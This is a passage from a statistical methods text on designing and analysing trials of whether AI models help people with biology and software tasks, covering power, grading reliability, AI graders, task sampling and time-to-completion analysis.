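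The risk difference, −1.4 percentage points with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, is much more precise. When success is rare, the variance p(1 − p) is small, so the difference between two low rates varies little from trial to trial even though their ratio varies a lot. The interval excludes the 21.6 points in the plan and the 15 points implied by the survey medians. The result is informative about how many extra novices would succeed with mid-2025 models under these conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether AI doubled or halved the chance of success.

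Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed control success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12.3% and 17.4% in the AI arm. The simple formula gives slightly lower power, 34% and 67%. A trial would need about 250 people per arm to detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate with 80% power.

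A repeat of the same size could easily be uninformative too. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction, after learning the result, of 7% for the AI arm in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the control rate stays at 6.6%, a trial would need about 510 people per arm to detect a rise to 11%. A trial with 76 per arm would have about 25% power to detect it.

### Were the stages independent?

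*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says that end-to-end success is the product of the success rates for each task, so one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The conclusion is right, but multiplying the rates assumes that the tasks are independent, and these were far from it. Multiplying the observed stage rates gives 1.2% for the control arm and 2.0% for the AI arm, or one or two people in each. In fact, five people in the control arm and four in the AI arm completed the sequence.

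The rule that participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production explains part of the gap. If everyone who produced virus had passed cell culture, and cloning was independent, the expected rates would be 2.2% for controls and 2.8% for the AI arm. The rest presumably reflects differences between people. Five of the nine controls who produced virus also succeeded at cloning (56%), compared with 18% of all controls. In the AI arm, 4 of the 14 who produced virus did so (29%), compared with 16% of the whole arm.

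The percentage may have been lower with AI (29% against 56%) because AI helped less able people to produce virus. With 9 and 14 people, chance could also account for much of the difference. The comparison therefore does not show that AI made able people worse at cloning.

A later reanalysis of the cloning task shows how much such percentages depend on the way researchers record each stage. In the original data, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable method. Only 29 people could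 still have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step was 12 of 29 (41%), rather than the 12 of 56 (21%) that the original data suggested.

The recoding leaves the randomised result unchanged at 12 of 77, but it changes the explanation, because participants chose the materials at a computer, where AI might have been expected to help most. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice from the models, as well as a lack of manual skill, held people back. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly with a weaker model were probably more capable than the others. The recoded counts cover only the AI arm, so they cannot show whether AI helped at either step.

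### Milestones and the furthest step reached

A pass-or-fail outcome is the same for someone who failed at the last step and someone who never started. The researchers had three ways to recover some of the lost information: the milestones, the furthest step each person reached, and a model that pooled the tasks.

The AI arm reached the pre-registered milestones more often in cell culture (75.3% against 64.5%), cloning (28.6% against 23.7%) and the final measurement task (18.2% against 9.2%), and about equally often in virus production (13.0% against 13.2%). None of these differences was significant. A milestone is useful evidence about success only if it is a step towards it, and the virus production milestone may not have been. Ten people in the AI arm met that milestone, but 14 met the success criterion, which measured a different property of the sample.

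For a finer measure, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. A larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached every step except the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same participants are counted at every step. Someone who never starts a task lowers their arm's rate at every step of that task, so a small difference in how many people start can put one arm ahead at all of them.

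The researchers then fitted a proportional-odds model, a type of ordinal regression, which is used for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them. For any step, the model compares the odds of getting at least that far in the two arms, and it assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every step of a task. With an odds ratio of 1.5, for example, if 60% of controls reach a step, 69% of the AI arm reach it, and if 10% of controls reach a step, 14% of the AI arm do. For the four tasks, the estimated probability that the odds ratio exceeded 1 ranged from 81% to 96%. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

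Ordinal outcomes can greatly reduce the required sample. A standard approximation is

n per arm = 6(zα + zβ)² / [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σp³)]

Here ln OR is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. Each p is the share of all participants, in both arms together, who finish at a given step, and Σp³ is the sum of the cubes of these shares. Suppose the true odds ratio is 2 and the trial uses a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If the outcome is end-to-end success and 6.6% of controls achieve it, the trial needs about 300 people per arm. If the outcome is a milestone that about half of all participants reach, it needs about 103 per arm. If the researchers record six levels of progress, with equal numbers finishing at each, it needs about 80 per arm.

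So most of the saving comes from measuring something that about half the participants achieve, and dividing the task into finer steps adds less. Most of the milestones in this trial came too late to help much. Outside cell culture, between 9% and 29% of participants reached them. A pilot could have shown where people were getting stuck, and the researchers could then have set a milestone that about half would reach.

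The saving also depends on the odds ratio being the same at every stage, and the cloning results give some reason to doubt that it is. The odds ratio was about 1.3 at the milestone and 0.8 at full success. Chance could easily produce that difference in a trial of this size, but so could a model that helped people with early steps and misled them on later ones. When the odds ratio varies between stages, the ordinal estimate is an average in which early steps can outweigh the final one.

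### Why early progress need not mean final success

Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually. This is plausible for people who ran out of time, but less so if the next step is hard for everyone. Suppose AI doubles the share who reach the last step from 20% to 40%, but only one in ten of them can pass it. End-to-end success then rises from 2% to 4%, or from about 1.5 people to 3 in an arm of 76. No trial of this size could detect that difference.

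AI models can help novices start a task sooner but can also lead them in the wrong direction. In the cloning task, participants in the AI arm first requested materials sooner than the controls, but the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". People who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. That comparison was not randomised, though, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

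End-to-end success should remain the primary outcome for a decision about misuse, because partial progress does not produce a virus. Progress measures are more useful for showing which stages AI already helps with, and therefore where a later model might raise the end-to-end success rate.

### Pooling the five tasks

The researchers chose the pooled model after the trial, because low completion rates had limited the power of the planned tests. It is a Bayesian model of all the pass-or-fail results, in which the odds of success depend on the task's difficulty, the participant's skill, and the effect of AI on that task. The model treats the five AI effects as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate towards their average. This partial pooling moves an estimate furthest when a task has few successes.

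For the core sequence, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data, model and prior) from 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is higher than the raw ratio of 0.79 because the AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, so the model treats part of that arm's poor cloning result as chance. For a new "typical" task of the same kind, the estimate is 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps. The researchers used weakly informative priors, which rule out only extreme values.

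The case for accepting these estimates depends largely on whether the tasks are alike. If AI explains routine procedures well and designs DNA badly, pooling hides a real weakness by moving the cloning result towards the average. The researchers chose the model by cross-validation, which scores models on how well they predict results left out of the fitting. Allowing for individual skill improved the score greatly, by about 54, but partial pooling improved it by only about 2 compared with treating the AI effects as unrelated. Five tasks are too few to show how much AI's effect varies between tasks, so the pooling is mostly an assumption, though a reasonable one. The alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed more on individual tasks.

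The 1.42-fold gain applies to one task, and over three independent tasks it would compound to a factor of 2.9. It cannot apply to every task, because 78% of the controls passed the preparatory one, and a 1.42-fold gain there would put the AI arm above 100%. Anyone using the trial to judge end-to-end uplift should quote the 1.32 with its interval, say that the analysis was post hoc, and report the pre-registered 0.79 alongside it.

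### What carries over to experts

All the participants were novices, so a designer can learn little about experts from the success rates. Hong and colleagues argue that people with training can recognise a wrong answer, ask sharper questions and fit a model's suggestions into work they already understand. Experts might therefore gain more than novices from the same model, though they might gain less on routine stages, where they already know what to do.

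The arithmetic of stages also applies to trials of experts, where adding stages can reduce the sample size needed. Suppose experts pass each stage 90% of the time and AI raises this to 95%. With a single stage, a trial needs about 340 people per arm. With three independent stages, end-to-end success rises from 73% to 86%, and the trial needs about 120 per arm. With ten, it rises from 35% to 60%, and the trial needs about 46 per arm. A long task can therefore be a good outcome measure for people who usually pass each stage, but it is a very poor one for people who usually fail.

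This advantage disappears if AI helps with only one stage. If AI raises success at one of the ten stages from 90% to 95%, end-to-end success rises by about two percentage points, and the trial would need about 7,600 people per arm. Researchers who expect AI to help with a specific bottleneck should make that stage the primary outcome and have every participant attempt it. Correlation between stages also reduces the advantage, but that correlation may be weaker among carefully selected experts, who differ less in skill than unselected volunteers.

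Success is harder to define for experts. In its post on the trial, METR points out that researchers can assess novices against an established procedure, whereas a trial of experts working on something new has no agreed end point. METR also credits the trial with settling how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. No comparable baseline exists for experts in the laboratory. The virologists predicted that 30% of controls would complete the core sequence, more than four times the actual rate, which suggests that designers should not rely on specialists to guess a baseline for experts.

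A small pilot gives a poor estimate of a rare success rate. If the true end-to-end rate is 6.6%, a pilot with ten people has about an even chance of seeing no successes. Multiplying stage rates from a pilot is no safer, because the errors multiply too. If each of three rates is overestimated by a quarter, their product is almost twice the true figure. A designer with few experts to pilot with should therefore plan for a range of stage rates, including pessimistic ones, and check whether the trial would still be worth running if the lowest rates were correct.

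## Accuracy scores, graders and the choice of tasks

When few participants finish a task, researchers can learn more by grading the quality of everyone's work than by counting successes. The result then depends on the rubric, the graders and the tasks chosen, each of which adds error.

### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. The grader decides which criteria a piece of work meets and adds up the points. Small faults in a rubric can spoil a comparison. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, one part of a long task had ten criteria, but the instructions for human participants left out a section that accounted for three of them, so the researchers graded people on the other seven. The two arms could still be compared with each other, but the researchers had graded AI models working alone on all ten criteria, so people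 and models were no longer graded on the same test.

Strict marking can make a moderate gain look dramatic. Many of the study's questions asked participants to pick every correct statement from a list, and an answer with any mistake got no credit. On one set of virology questions, controls got 5.1% right and the AI arm got 27.7%. If every question had five statements and people judged each one independently, those scores would mean judging 55% and 77% of single statements correctly. The researchers also counted the changes needed to correct each answer, and the AI arm's answers needed fewer.

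Criteria that depend on each other add noise. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point criteria, 50% of people meet each one, and chance is the only source of variation. If the criteria are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If five of them depend on the same early step, so that people gain or lose those five points together, the standard deviation is 2.7. An AI system that raises every rate to 60% adds one point on average in both cases, but a trial with the linked criteria needs three times as many people to detect it. Graders can avoid much of this noise by giving credit for later steps that follow from the participant's own earlier answer, even if that answer was wrong. But a plan with a fatal early mistake would still fail, which matters for decisions about misuse, so researchers may want to record scores both with and without this credit.

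A task can also be too hard or too easy. On one of the study's three coding tasks, neither arm scored at all. Because of this floor effect, the result cannot show whether AI brought anyone closer to a solution. Experts are more likely to hit the ceiling, or maximum score. Suppose controls would average 90 on a test with no upper limit, with a standard deviation of 20, and AI would add 10 points. If the real test stops at 100, the observed gain shrinks to 6 points, and the trial needs about 62 people per arm instead of 50. A pilot can show whether controls score near the middle of the scale, where scores can rise or fall.

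### Random grading error

Two experts who grade the same piece of work often give it different scores. Reliability is the share of the variance in recorded scores that reflects real differences in performance and not grading error. Random error leaves the average difference between the arms unchanged but widens the scatter, so the standardised effect shrinks:

observed d = true d × √reliability

The required sample is inversely proportional to d², so it grows by a factor of 1/reliability. At a reliability of 0.6, a true d of 0.8 is observed as 0.62, and the sample grows by two thirds, from about 20 people per arm to about 33.

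Averaging the scores of several independent graders reduces noise. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). A second grader raises a reliability of 0.6 to 0.75, so the trial needs about 26 people per arm. That is 14 fewer participants in total than with one grader, but 104 gradings instead of 66. The second grader is worth having if a participant costs more than about three gradings, which is very likely when participants are experts who work for a whole day. The four to six graders that Gupta and colleagues used would raise a reliability of 0.6 to between 0.86 and 0.90, and more graders than that would add little.

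Researchers can estimate r by having two people grade the same work independently and correlating their scores. The correlation misses errors that both graders share, such as a mistake in the answer key. Raw percentage agreement is a poor substitute, because two graders who each pass 10% of the work at random will agree 82% of the time.

Reliability also depends on how much participants differ in true performance, which matters a great deal in trials of experts. If true performance has a standard deviation of 20 points and reliability is 0.6, the grading error has a standard deviation of about 16 points. Among selected specialists, the standard deviation of true performance might be only 10 points. With the same graders and rubric, reliability would then fall to 0.27. To detect a 10-point gain, a trial of these specialists would need 13 people per arm with perfect grading and about 46 with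 the real graders. Recruiting similar people therefore loses much of its advantage unless the grading is precise enough to tell them apart.

A designer who takes the standard deviation from a pilot with the same graders and similar participants should not make this correction, because the pilot scores already include the grading error.

### Errors that favour one arm

More participants can compensate for random error, but not for an error that favours one arm. Suppose an AI system has no effect, but graders give work from the AI arm 3 extra points on average because it is longer and better organised. With a standard deviation of 20 and a one-sided 5% test, the trial will falsely show uplift 19% of the time with 50 people per arm, 44% with 200 and 77% with 500.

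People who use AI write differently. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, free-text responses from the AI arm were about 38 words longer on average (95% confidence interval 24 to 51), contained more step-by-step lists and were slightly less clear. The researchers concluded that the text often came from the models. Most of the benchmarks were multiple choice, so style had little chance to affect those scores, but it could easily affect scores in a trial that grades reports or plans.

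Style can also undo the blinding, because a grader who recognises a chatbot's phrasing knows which arm the work came from even if every label has been removed. Researchers can ask graders to guess the arm after scoring each piece. If they guess right much more than half the time, either the blind has failed or the AI arm's work is visibly better, and researchers can't tell which from the guesses alone. It is safer to prevent the problem with short answer fields, a word limit and criteria that refer to specific content. Rewriting all the work in one style hides the arm more thoroughly, but it can correct or introduce mistakes.

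### AI graders

An AI model can grade every piece of work many times at little cost, which is useful when expert graders are scarce. The repeated scores may agree closely, but they share the model's biases, so ten runs of one model are not equivalent to ten independent graders. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift* cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. Newer models may behave differently, but any bias towards AI-written text would favour the AI arm.

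High overall agreement with experts does not rule this out. An AI grader that matched the experts exactly, except that it added 3 points to all work from the AI arm, would have a correlation with them above 0.99 and still produce all the false alarms in the example above. Researchers therefore need to compare AI and expert scores separately in each arm, which takes more double grading than most small trials can do. If the difference between AI and expert scores has a standard deviation of 10 points across pieces of work, detecting a 3-point bias with 80% power takes about 137 pieces per arm.

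Testing the grader directly takes fewer resources. An editor takes real answers and writes a longer, chatbot-like version of each without changing the content, and the grader scores both versions separately. If the difference between the paired scores has the same standard deviation, about 69 pairs are enough. The same experiment works on human graders, though they should not see both versions close together.

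An AI grader can also be consistent while measuring something different from what the study claims. The study's abstract reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That figure is the share of participants in whose text an AI annotator found no complaint about refusals or safety filters, so it counts people who never mentioned the safeguards along with those who found them easy to get round. Until researchers have tested an AI grader on the task in hand, experts should grade the primary outcome and use the AI model as an additional check.

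### Turning a score into pass or fail

Researchers often reduce a score to pass or fail because the result is easier to explain. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut at the median discards more than a third of the information, and the trial needs about 57% more people for the same power. A cut in the tail discards even more information. The table uses the earlier example, in which controls average 50 with a standard deviation of 20 and AI adds 10 points, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

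| Outcome | Controls who pass | AI arm who pass | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | – | – | about 50 |
| 50 or more | 50% | 69% | about 78 |
| 70 or more | 16% | 31% | about 95 |
| 80 or more | 7% | 16% | about 144 |
| 90 or more | 2.3% | 6.7% | about 270 |

Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study of 21,435 medical trials he wrote with the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. Two thirds of the trials had a binary outcome. These trials had larger samples on average than those with numerical outcomes, but larger standard errors and fewer significant results. Some medical outcomes, such as death, are naturally binary, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reducing a numerical score to pass or fail. But it does suggest that researchers who choose binary outcomes tend not to recruit enough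 people to make up for the lost precision.

Grading performance on several ordered levels preserves much more information than grading it on two. Harrell (2018) shows that, for the same sample size and power, a trial with an ordered outcome can detect smaller effects than one with a binary outcome. If scores are grouped into five bands with equal numbers of participants, a trial needs only about 11% more people than it would with the full score.

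Grading error distorts results more when the threshold is high, because many people score just below it and few score above it. In the example, 2.3% of controls truly reach 90. If the graders have a reliability of 0.6, about 6% of controls will appear to reach it, most of them people whose work the graders overrated. In the AI arm, the share rises from 6.7% to about 12%, so a true risk ratio of 2.9 appears as 2.0.

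Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, propose that medical trials assess significance and relevance separately. They reject the usual defence of a threshold, which is that it shows an effect is large enough to matter. An uplift trial could follow their advice by testing for a difference in full scores and then reporting, with its uncertainty, the share of each arm above a level of concern, such as OpenAI's 8 out of 10. A reader of Erik's post argued for using full scores by giving the example of a track coach, who times runners in seconds even though each runner will either make the team or not.

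A threshold is worth the loss of power when the consequences change there. A program that almost runs is of little use, and a nearly complete plan may be harmless. Another reader pointed out that a threshold can also detect a treatment that changes the spread of outcomes without changing the mean. Suppose AI helps the strongest participants and misleads the weakest, so that the average stays at 50 but the standard deviation rises from 20 to 30. The share who reach 90 then rises from 2.3% to 9.1%. A trial with about 140 people per arm would have 80% power to detect that increase, while a comparison of averages would show no effect, however many people took part. Erik agrees, but says that whether this sensitivity is welcome depends on the context. It often will be in misuse studies, where a few very capable people may be the main worry. Researchers must fix the threshold before they see the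 data, since otherwise they can choose the one that gives the result they want.

### Why the number of tasks matters

AI may help a lot with one task and mislead people on the next. A single-task trial can show that AI helps with that task, but decisions usually concern a whole class of tasks.

Statisticians call a factor random if its members are a sample of those the researchers might have used. Psychologists have long treated participants this way, but they often average over the words, faces or problems that participants respond to, as if no others were possible. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that this leads to many more false positives than the stated α. They recommend a mixed model, which combines fixed effects, such as the average effect of AI, with random effects for both people and tasks. For person i on task j, such a model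 is

Yij = β₀ + β₁c + Pi + Tj + pi c + tj c + eij

Here Y is the score, and c is ½ with AI and −½ without it, so β₁ is the average effect of AI. Pi is how much better or worse person i does than average, and Tj is how much easier or harder task j is. The terms pi and tj are the extra benefit from AI for person i and on task j. The last term, eij, is everything else, including grading error.

Suppose each arm has n people, and everyone does the same m tasks. Task difficulty then cancels out of the comparison, and the variance of the estimated effect is

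2σP²/n + τ²/m + 2σE²/(nm)

where σP² is the variance between people in the same arm, τ² is the variance of AI's effect between tasks, and σE² is the remaining variance. The middle term, τ²/m, does not contain n, so recruiting more people cannot reduce it.

Suppose σP² and σE² are both 200, so scores on a single task have a standard deviation of 20. Suppose also that AI adds 10 points on average and that this effect has a standard deviation of 10 between tasks, so AI lowers scores on about one task in six. The table gives the power of a one-sided 5% test of whether AI helps on tasks in general.

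| People per arm | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 48% | 69% |
| 50 | 24% | 58% | 86% |
| 100 | 25% | 64% | 95% |
| 500 | 26% | 71% | 99% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 72% | over 99% |

With five tasks, power cannot exceed 72%, however many people take part. Even these figures overstate power, because they are calculated as if the researchers knew how much AI's effect varies between tasks, which they cannot learn from a handful of tasks.

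Treating the tasks as fixed ignores this variation and makes the trial look more reliable than it is. If AI's effect varies between tasks as above but averages zero over all tasks of this kind, a five-task trial analysed this way will falsely find uplift about 17% of the time with 50 people per arm and 36% of the time with 500. The analysis correctly detects that AI helps on those five tasks, but it is a mistake to apply that result to other tasks.

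A claim about only these five tasks doesn't need this allowance. The τ²/m term drops out, and 50 people per arm give 94% power. Dropping the term is reasonable for the laboratory trial of 153 novices, whose core tasks were steps in one particular process, but not for a trial that samples questions from a benchmark and is then used to support the claim that AI helps novices with biology. Researchers rarely draw tasks at random from a defined list, so treating them as a random sample is an approximation, but it is closer to the truth than assuming that no other tasks exist.

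When tasks are long, an expert may have time for only one. Researchers can still use many tasks by giving different ones to different people. In the example, with 50 people per arm each doing one task, power is 51% if they are split equally across five tasks and 72% if they are split equally across 25, with two people per arm on each. Both designs take the same number of participant hours, but the second needs 25 rubrics instead of five, and graders must learn all of them.

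### A study with ten people and 206 questions

*LLM Novice Uplift* had one group with few people and another with few tasks. In the first, ten people, mostly without a science background, worked for two months on 206 questions from six benchmarks. They alternated between working with and without AI from one question to the next, in a fixed pattern rather than at random. Because each person worked in both conditions, differences in general ability largely cancelled out. The second group had 47 people with scientific or technical training and programming experience. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a condition and usually to a single long task. There were four such tasks with about 15 people on each, which is seven or eight per condition if the split was even.

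The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, although the abstract's wording suggests a ratio of success rates (a risk ratio). Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5. If the control rate is held at 5%, the interval corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy with AI. The difference between the two ratios matters more when success is common. With a control rate of 20%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives 51% accuracy with AI, while a risk ratio of 4.16 would give 83%.

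AI's measured effect varied widely between benchmarks, as these average scores show. The study gives no confidence intervals with them.

| Benchmark or task | Questions or tasks | Control | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One coding task | 1 | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology task | 1 | 58.2% | 53.4% |

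The AI arm scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was the long virology task, where the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that AI had less to add there because they had given both arms the key scientific paper, so nobody needed to search for it. That is plausible, but so few people did the task that chance is an equally good explanation. The evidence for uplift on the long tasks comes from small groups and only four tasks, one of which nobody could do.

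The study also reports that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most benchmarks. The extra time may explain part of the novices' advantage.

How far the overall result applies to other novices depends on the unit of analysis, which is what the analysis counts as one observation. The study does not specify the model behind the 4.16. For its measures of how people wrote and behaved, it describes a mixed model in which each response is one observation. That model allows for differences between people and between questions, and can let AI's effect vary between people. It does not let AI's effect vary between questions, so it leaves out the τ² term, and its intervals are probably too narrow for claims about biology questions in general. The 89.6%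 and the other percentages "of participants" for the AI condition fit a total of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the study probably counted some people once for each benchmark they worked on.

There were enough written questions, but too few people answering them. If the benefit of AI varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, that variation alone gives the average benefit across ten people a standard error of 3.2 points, however many questions each person answers. Forty people each answering a quarter as many questions would have produced the same number of answers to grade and halved that error.

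## Time as an outcome

Experts can often complete a task with or without AI, so a comparison of success rates may show no difference even when AI saves them hours. Measuring time can reveal the saving. But a few very slow participants can dominate an average, and researchers have to decide what time to record for people who never finish, or who finish quickly with a wrong answer.

### Ratios of typical times

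Task times are skewed because people can get stuck for many hours but can save only as much time as the task normally takes. Most times lie fairly close together and a few are very long. AI's effect is also easier to express as a percentage than in hours, since a tool that saves 12 minutes on a one-hour task will probably save more on a ten-hour one. Researchers usually handle both problems by analysing the logarithm of each time. This reduces the influence of the very long times and turns ratios into differences, so the methods for ordinary scores apply. Converting the result back gives a ratio of typical times.

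If r is the typical time with AI divided by the typical time without it, and σ is the standard deviation of the log times within each arm, then

n per arm = 2(zα + zβ)²σ² / (ln r)²

This is the formula for scores, with d equal to ln r divided by σ. With a σ of 0.7, about two thirds of people take between half and twice the typical time. A two-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about 16 people per arm to detect a halving of the time, 47 to detect a saving of a third, and 154 to detect a saving of 20%. Detecting the 20% saving takes about 79 people per arm if the scatter is smaller, with a σ of 0.5, and about 315 if σ is 1.

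If the log times follow a bell curve, an analysis of raw hours would need about 203 people per arm, compared with 154 for an analysis of log times. But the log analysis compares typical times, while an employer pays for total hours, which depend on the mean. A few very slow attempts can raise the mean even when the typical time falls. If AI cuts the typical time by 20% but raises σ from 0.7 to 1, because it occasionally misleads people badly, the mean time rises by about 3%. Researchers should therefore check whether the spread of log times differs between the arms, and also report mean times if the decision is about cost.

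### People who never finish

Comparing average times only among people who finished can reverse the result. Suppose each arm has 100 people and a limit of 20 hours. In the control arm, the 50 strongest people finish in 10 hours and nobody else finishes. In the AI arm, the 50 strongest finish in 8 hours, and 40 of the others finish in 18. AI has helped nearly everyone, but the average time among finishers is 10 hours without it and 12.4 hours with it. The AI arm's average is higher because it includes 40 slower people who would not have finished without AI.

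The researchers know only that the participants who ran out of time needed more than 20 hours. Statisticians call such times censored. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, makes use of this partial information.

The basic tool of survival analysis is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of people still unfinished at each moment. If ten people start a task and two finish at hour 3, the curve falls to 80%. One person then goes home at hour 4 without finishing. When one of the remaining seven finishes at hour 5, the curve falls to 80% × 6/7, or 69%. The person who went home counts in the calculation only until hour 4.

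This assumes that people who leave would have done as well as those who stay. The assumption is harmless when the session ends for everyone at once. But people often leave because they are stuck, and the curve then overestimates how many would have finished. If giving up counts as failure, researchers can keep those who leave in the calculation as unfinished until the trial ends.

### Power depends on completions

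Researchers usually compare two such curves with the log-rank test. If AI makes no difference, everyone still working should be equally likely to finish next. For example, if 20 people in the AI arm and 30 controls are still working, then the next person to finish has a 40% chance of being in the AI arm. The test adds up the differences between the actual and expected results over all completions.

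The size of the effect is usually expressed as a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which people who are still working finish, and the hazard ratio is the AI arm's hazard divided by the control arm's. A ratio above 1 is bad news when the event is death, but here it means that AI speeds people up. With equal arms, Schoenfeld's formula gives the number of completions that a trial needs, counting both arms together:

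completions = 4(zα + zβ)² / (ln HR)²

To detect a hazard ratio of 2 with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, a trial needs about 65 participants to finish the task. That means enrolling about 82 people if 80% finish, or about 650 if only 10% do.

A hazard ratio of 2 means that people finish in half the time only if their chance of finishing in the next minute stays constant as they work. On most tasks, almost nobody finishes in the first few minutes, and the chance then grows. If it grows in proportion to the time already spent, a hazard ratio of 2 reduces completion time by only 29%.

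The formula also assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout the task. An AI system that gets people started quickly but doesn't help with the last step would violate this assumption. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* explains that the estimated hazard ratio is then a type of average over the times at which people finished. A longer session could therefore give a different estimate for the same system.

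Royston and Parmar (2011), in *Survival analysis*, point out that without censoring, researchers would almost certainly prefer to compare times directly. The restricted mean time comes close to this. It is the average time across all participants, with anyone who has not finished by a chosen cut-off assigned the cut-off time. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* notes that this average is also the area under the survival curve up to the cut-off. In the example with a 20-hour limit, the restricted mean is 15 hours for the controls and 13.2 hours for the AI arm, which shows a saving of 1.8 hours that the comparison among finishers hid.

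*Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) describes how to design trials around this measure. Planning takes more guesswork than with the log-rank test because the required sample size depends on the whole shape of both survival curves. *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* (Herrmann and Blanche, 2026) warns that poor guesses can leave a trial underpowered, and examines designs that let researchers adjust the sample size partway through.

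### Cell culture in the laboratory trial

In Hong and colleagues' trial of 153 novices, the restricted mean for cell culture, with a cut-off of 53 days, was 33.3 days in the AI arm and 39.3 days in the control arm, a difference of 6.0 days (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 11.1 days, P = 0.02). Half of the AI arm had succeeded by about day 31 and half of the controls by about day 45. The AI arm needed a median of three attempts, compared with four in the control arm.

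The restricted means showed no significant difference for any other task or for the core sequence. The log-rank tests gave the same results except on the preparatory pipetting task, which the AI arm passed sooner (one-sided P = 0.016), at a median of two days instead of three. The restricted mean is poorly suited to detecting a one-day difference like this because about a fifth of participants never passed the task, and each of them counts as up to 53 days.

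The number of completions largely determined the trial's statistical power. Ninety-five people succeeded at cell culture, which gives a one-sided log-rank test about 96% power to detect a hazard ratio of 2. Nine people completed the core sequence, so the same test has about 27% power to detect that effect.

More people in the AI arm succeeded, which lowers the restricted mean even if the successful ones were no quicker. The six-day difference therefore does not mean that people with AI worked six days faster. Participants also worked on several tasks in parallel and chose which to do first, so those with AI may have given cell culture priority. For this reason Hong and colleagues treat time as a proxy for the efficiency of the whole workflow. They planned the time comparisons as exploratory, and only this one of the six restricted means differed significantly. They also censored people who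 left, whereas the main analysis counted them as failures, so the time result estimates what would have happened if nobody had left. A trial that sets one task at a time and records hours of work would measure speed more directly.

### METR's trial of 16 developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) got a lot of information from only 16 expert software developers by studying 246 of their tasks. The developers had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each one listed real bugs and features that needed work, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task only after these predictions were made. They used a simulated coin flip for all but 25 early tasks, and leaving those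 out barely changes the result.

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tools or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. Becker and colleagues decided against paying a bonus per completed task because it might have led developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

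Developers reported their active working time, including time spent revising code after other programmers reviewed it, but not time spent waiting for the review. Because self-reports can be wrong, most developers also recorded their screens. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recorded time and 24% by self-report.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The gap between belief and measurement is a strong reason not to rely on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

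Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression on log times:

ln T = α + β × AI + δ × ln F + error

Here T is the time taken, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. Including the forecast corrects for differences in difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106. Without this correction, the raw averages showed a slowdown of 34%.

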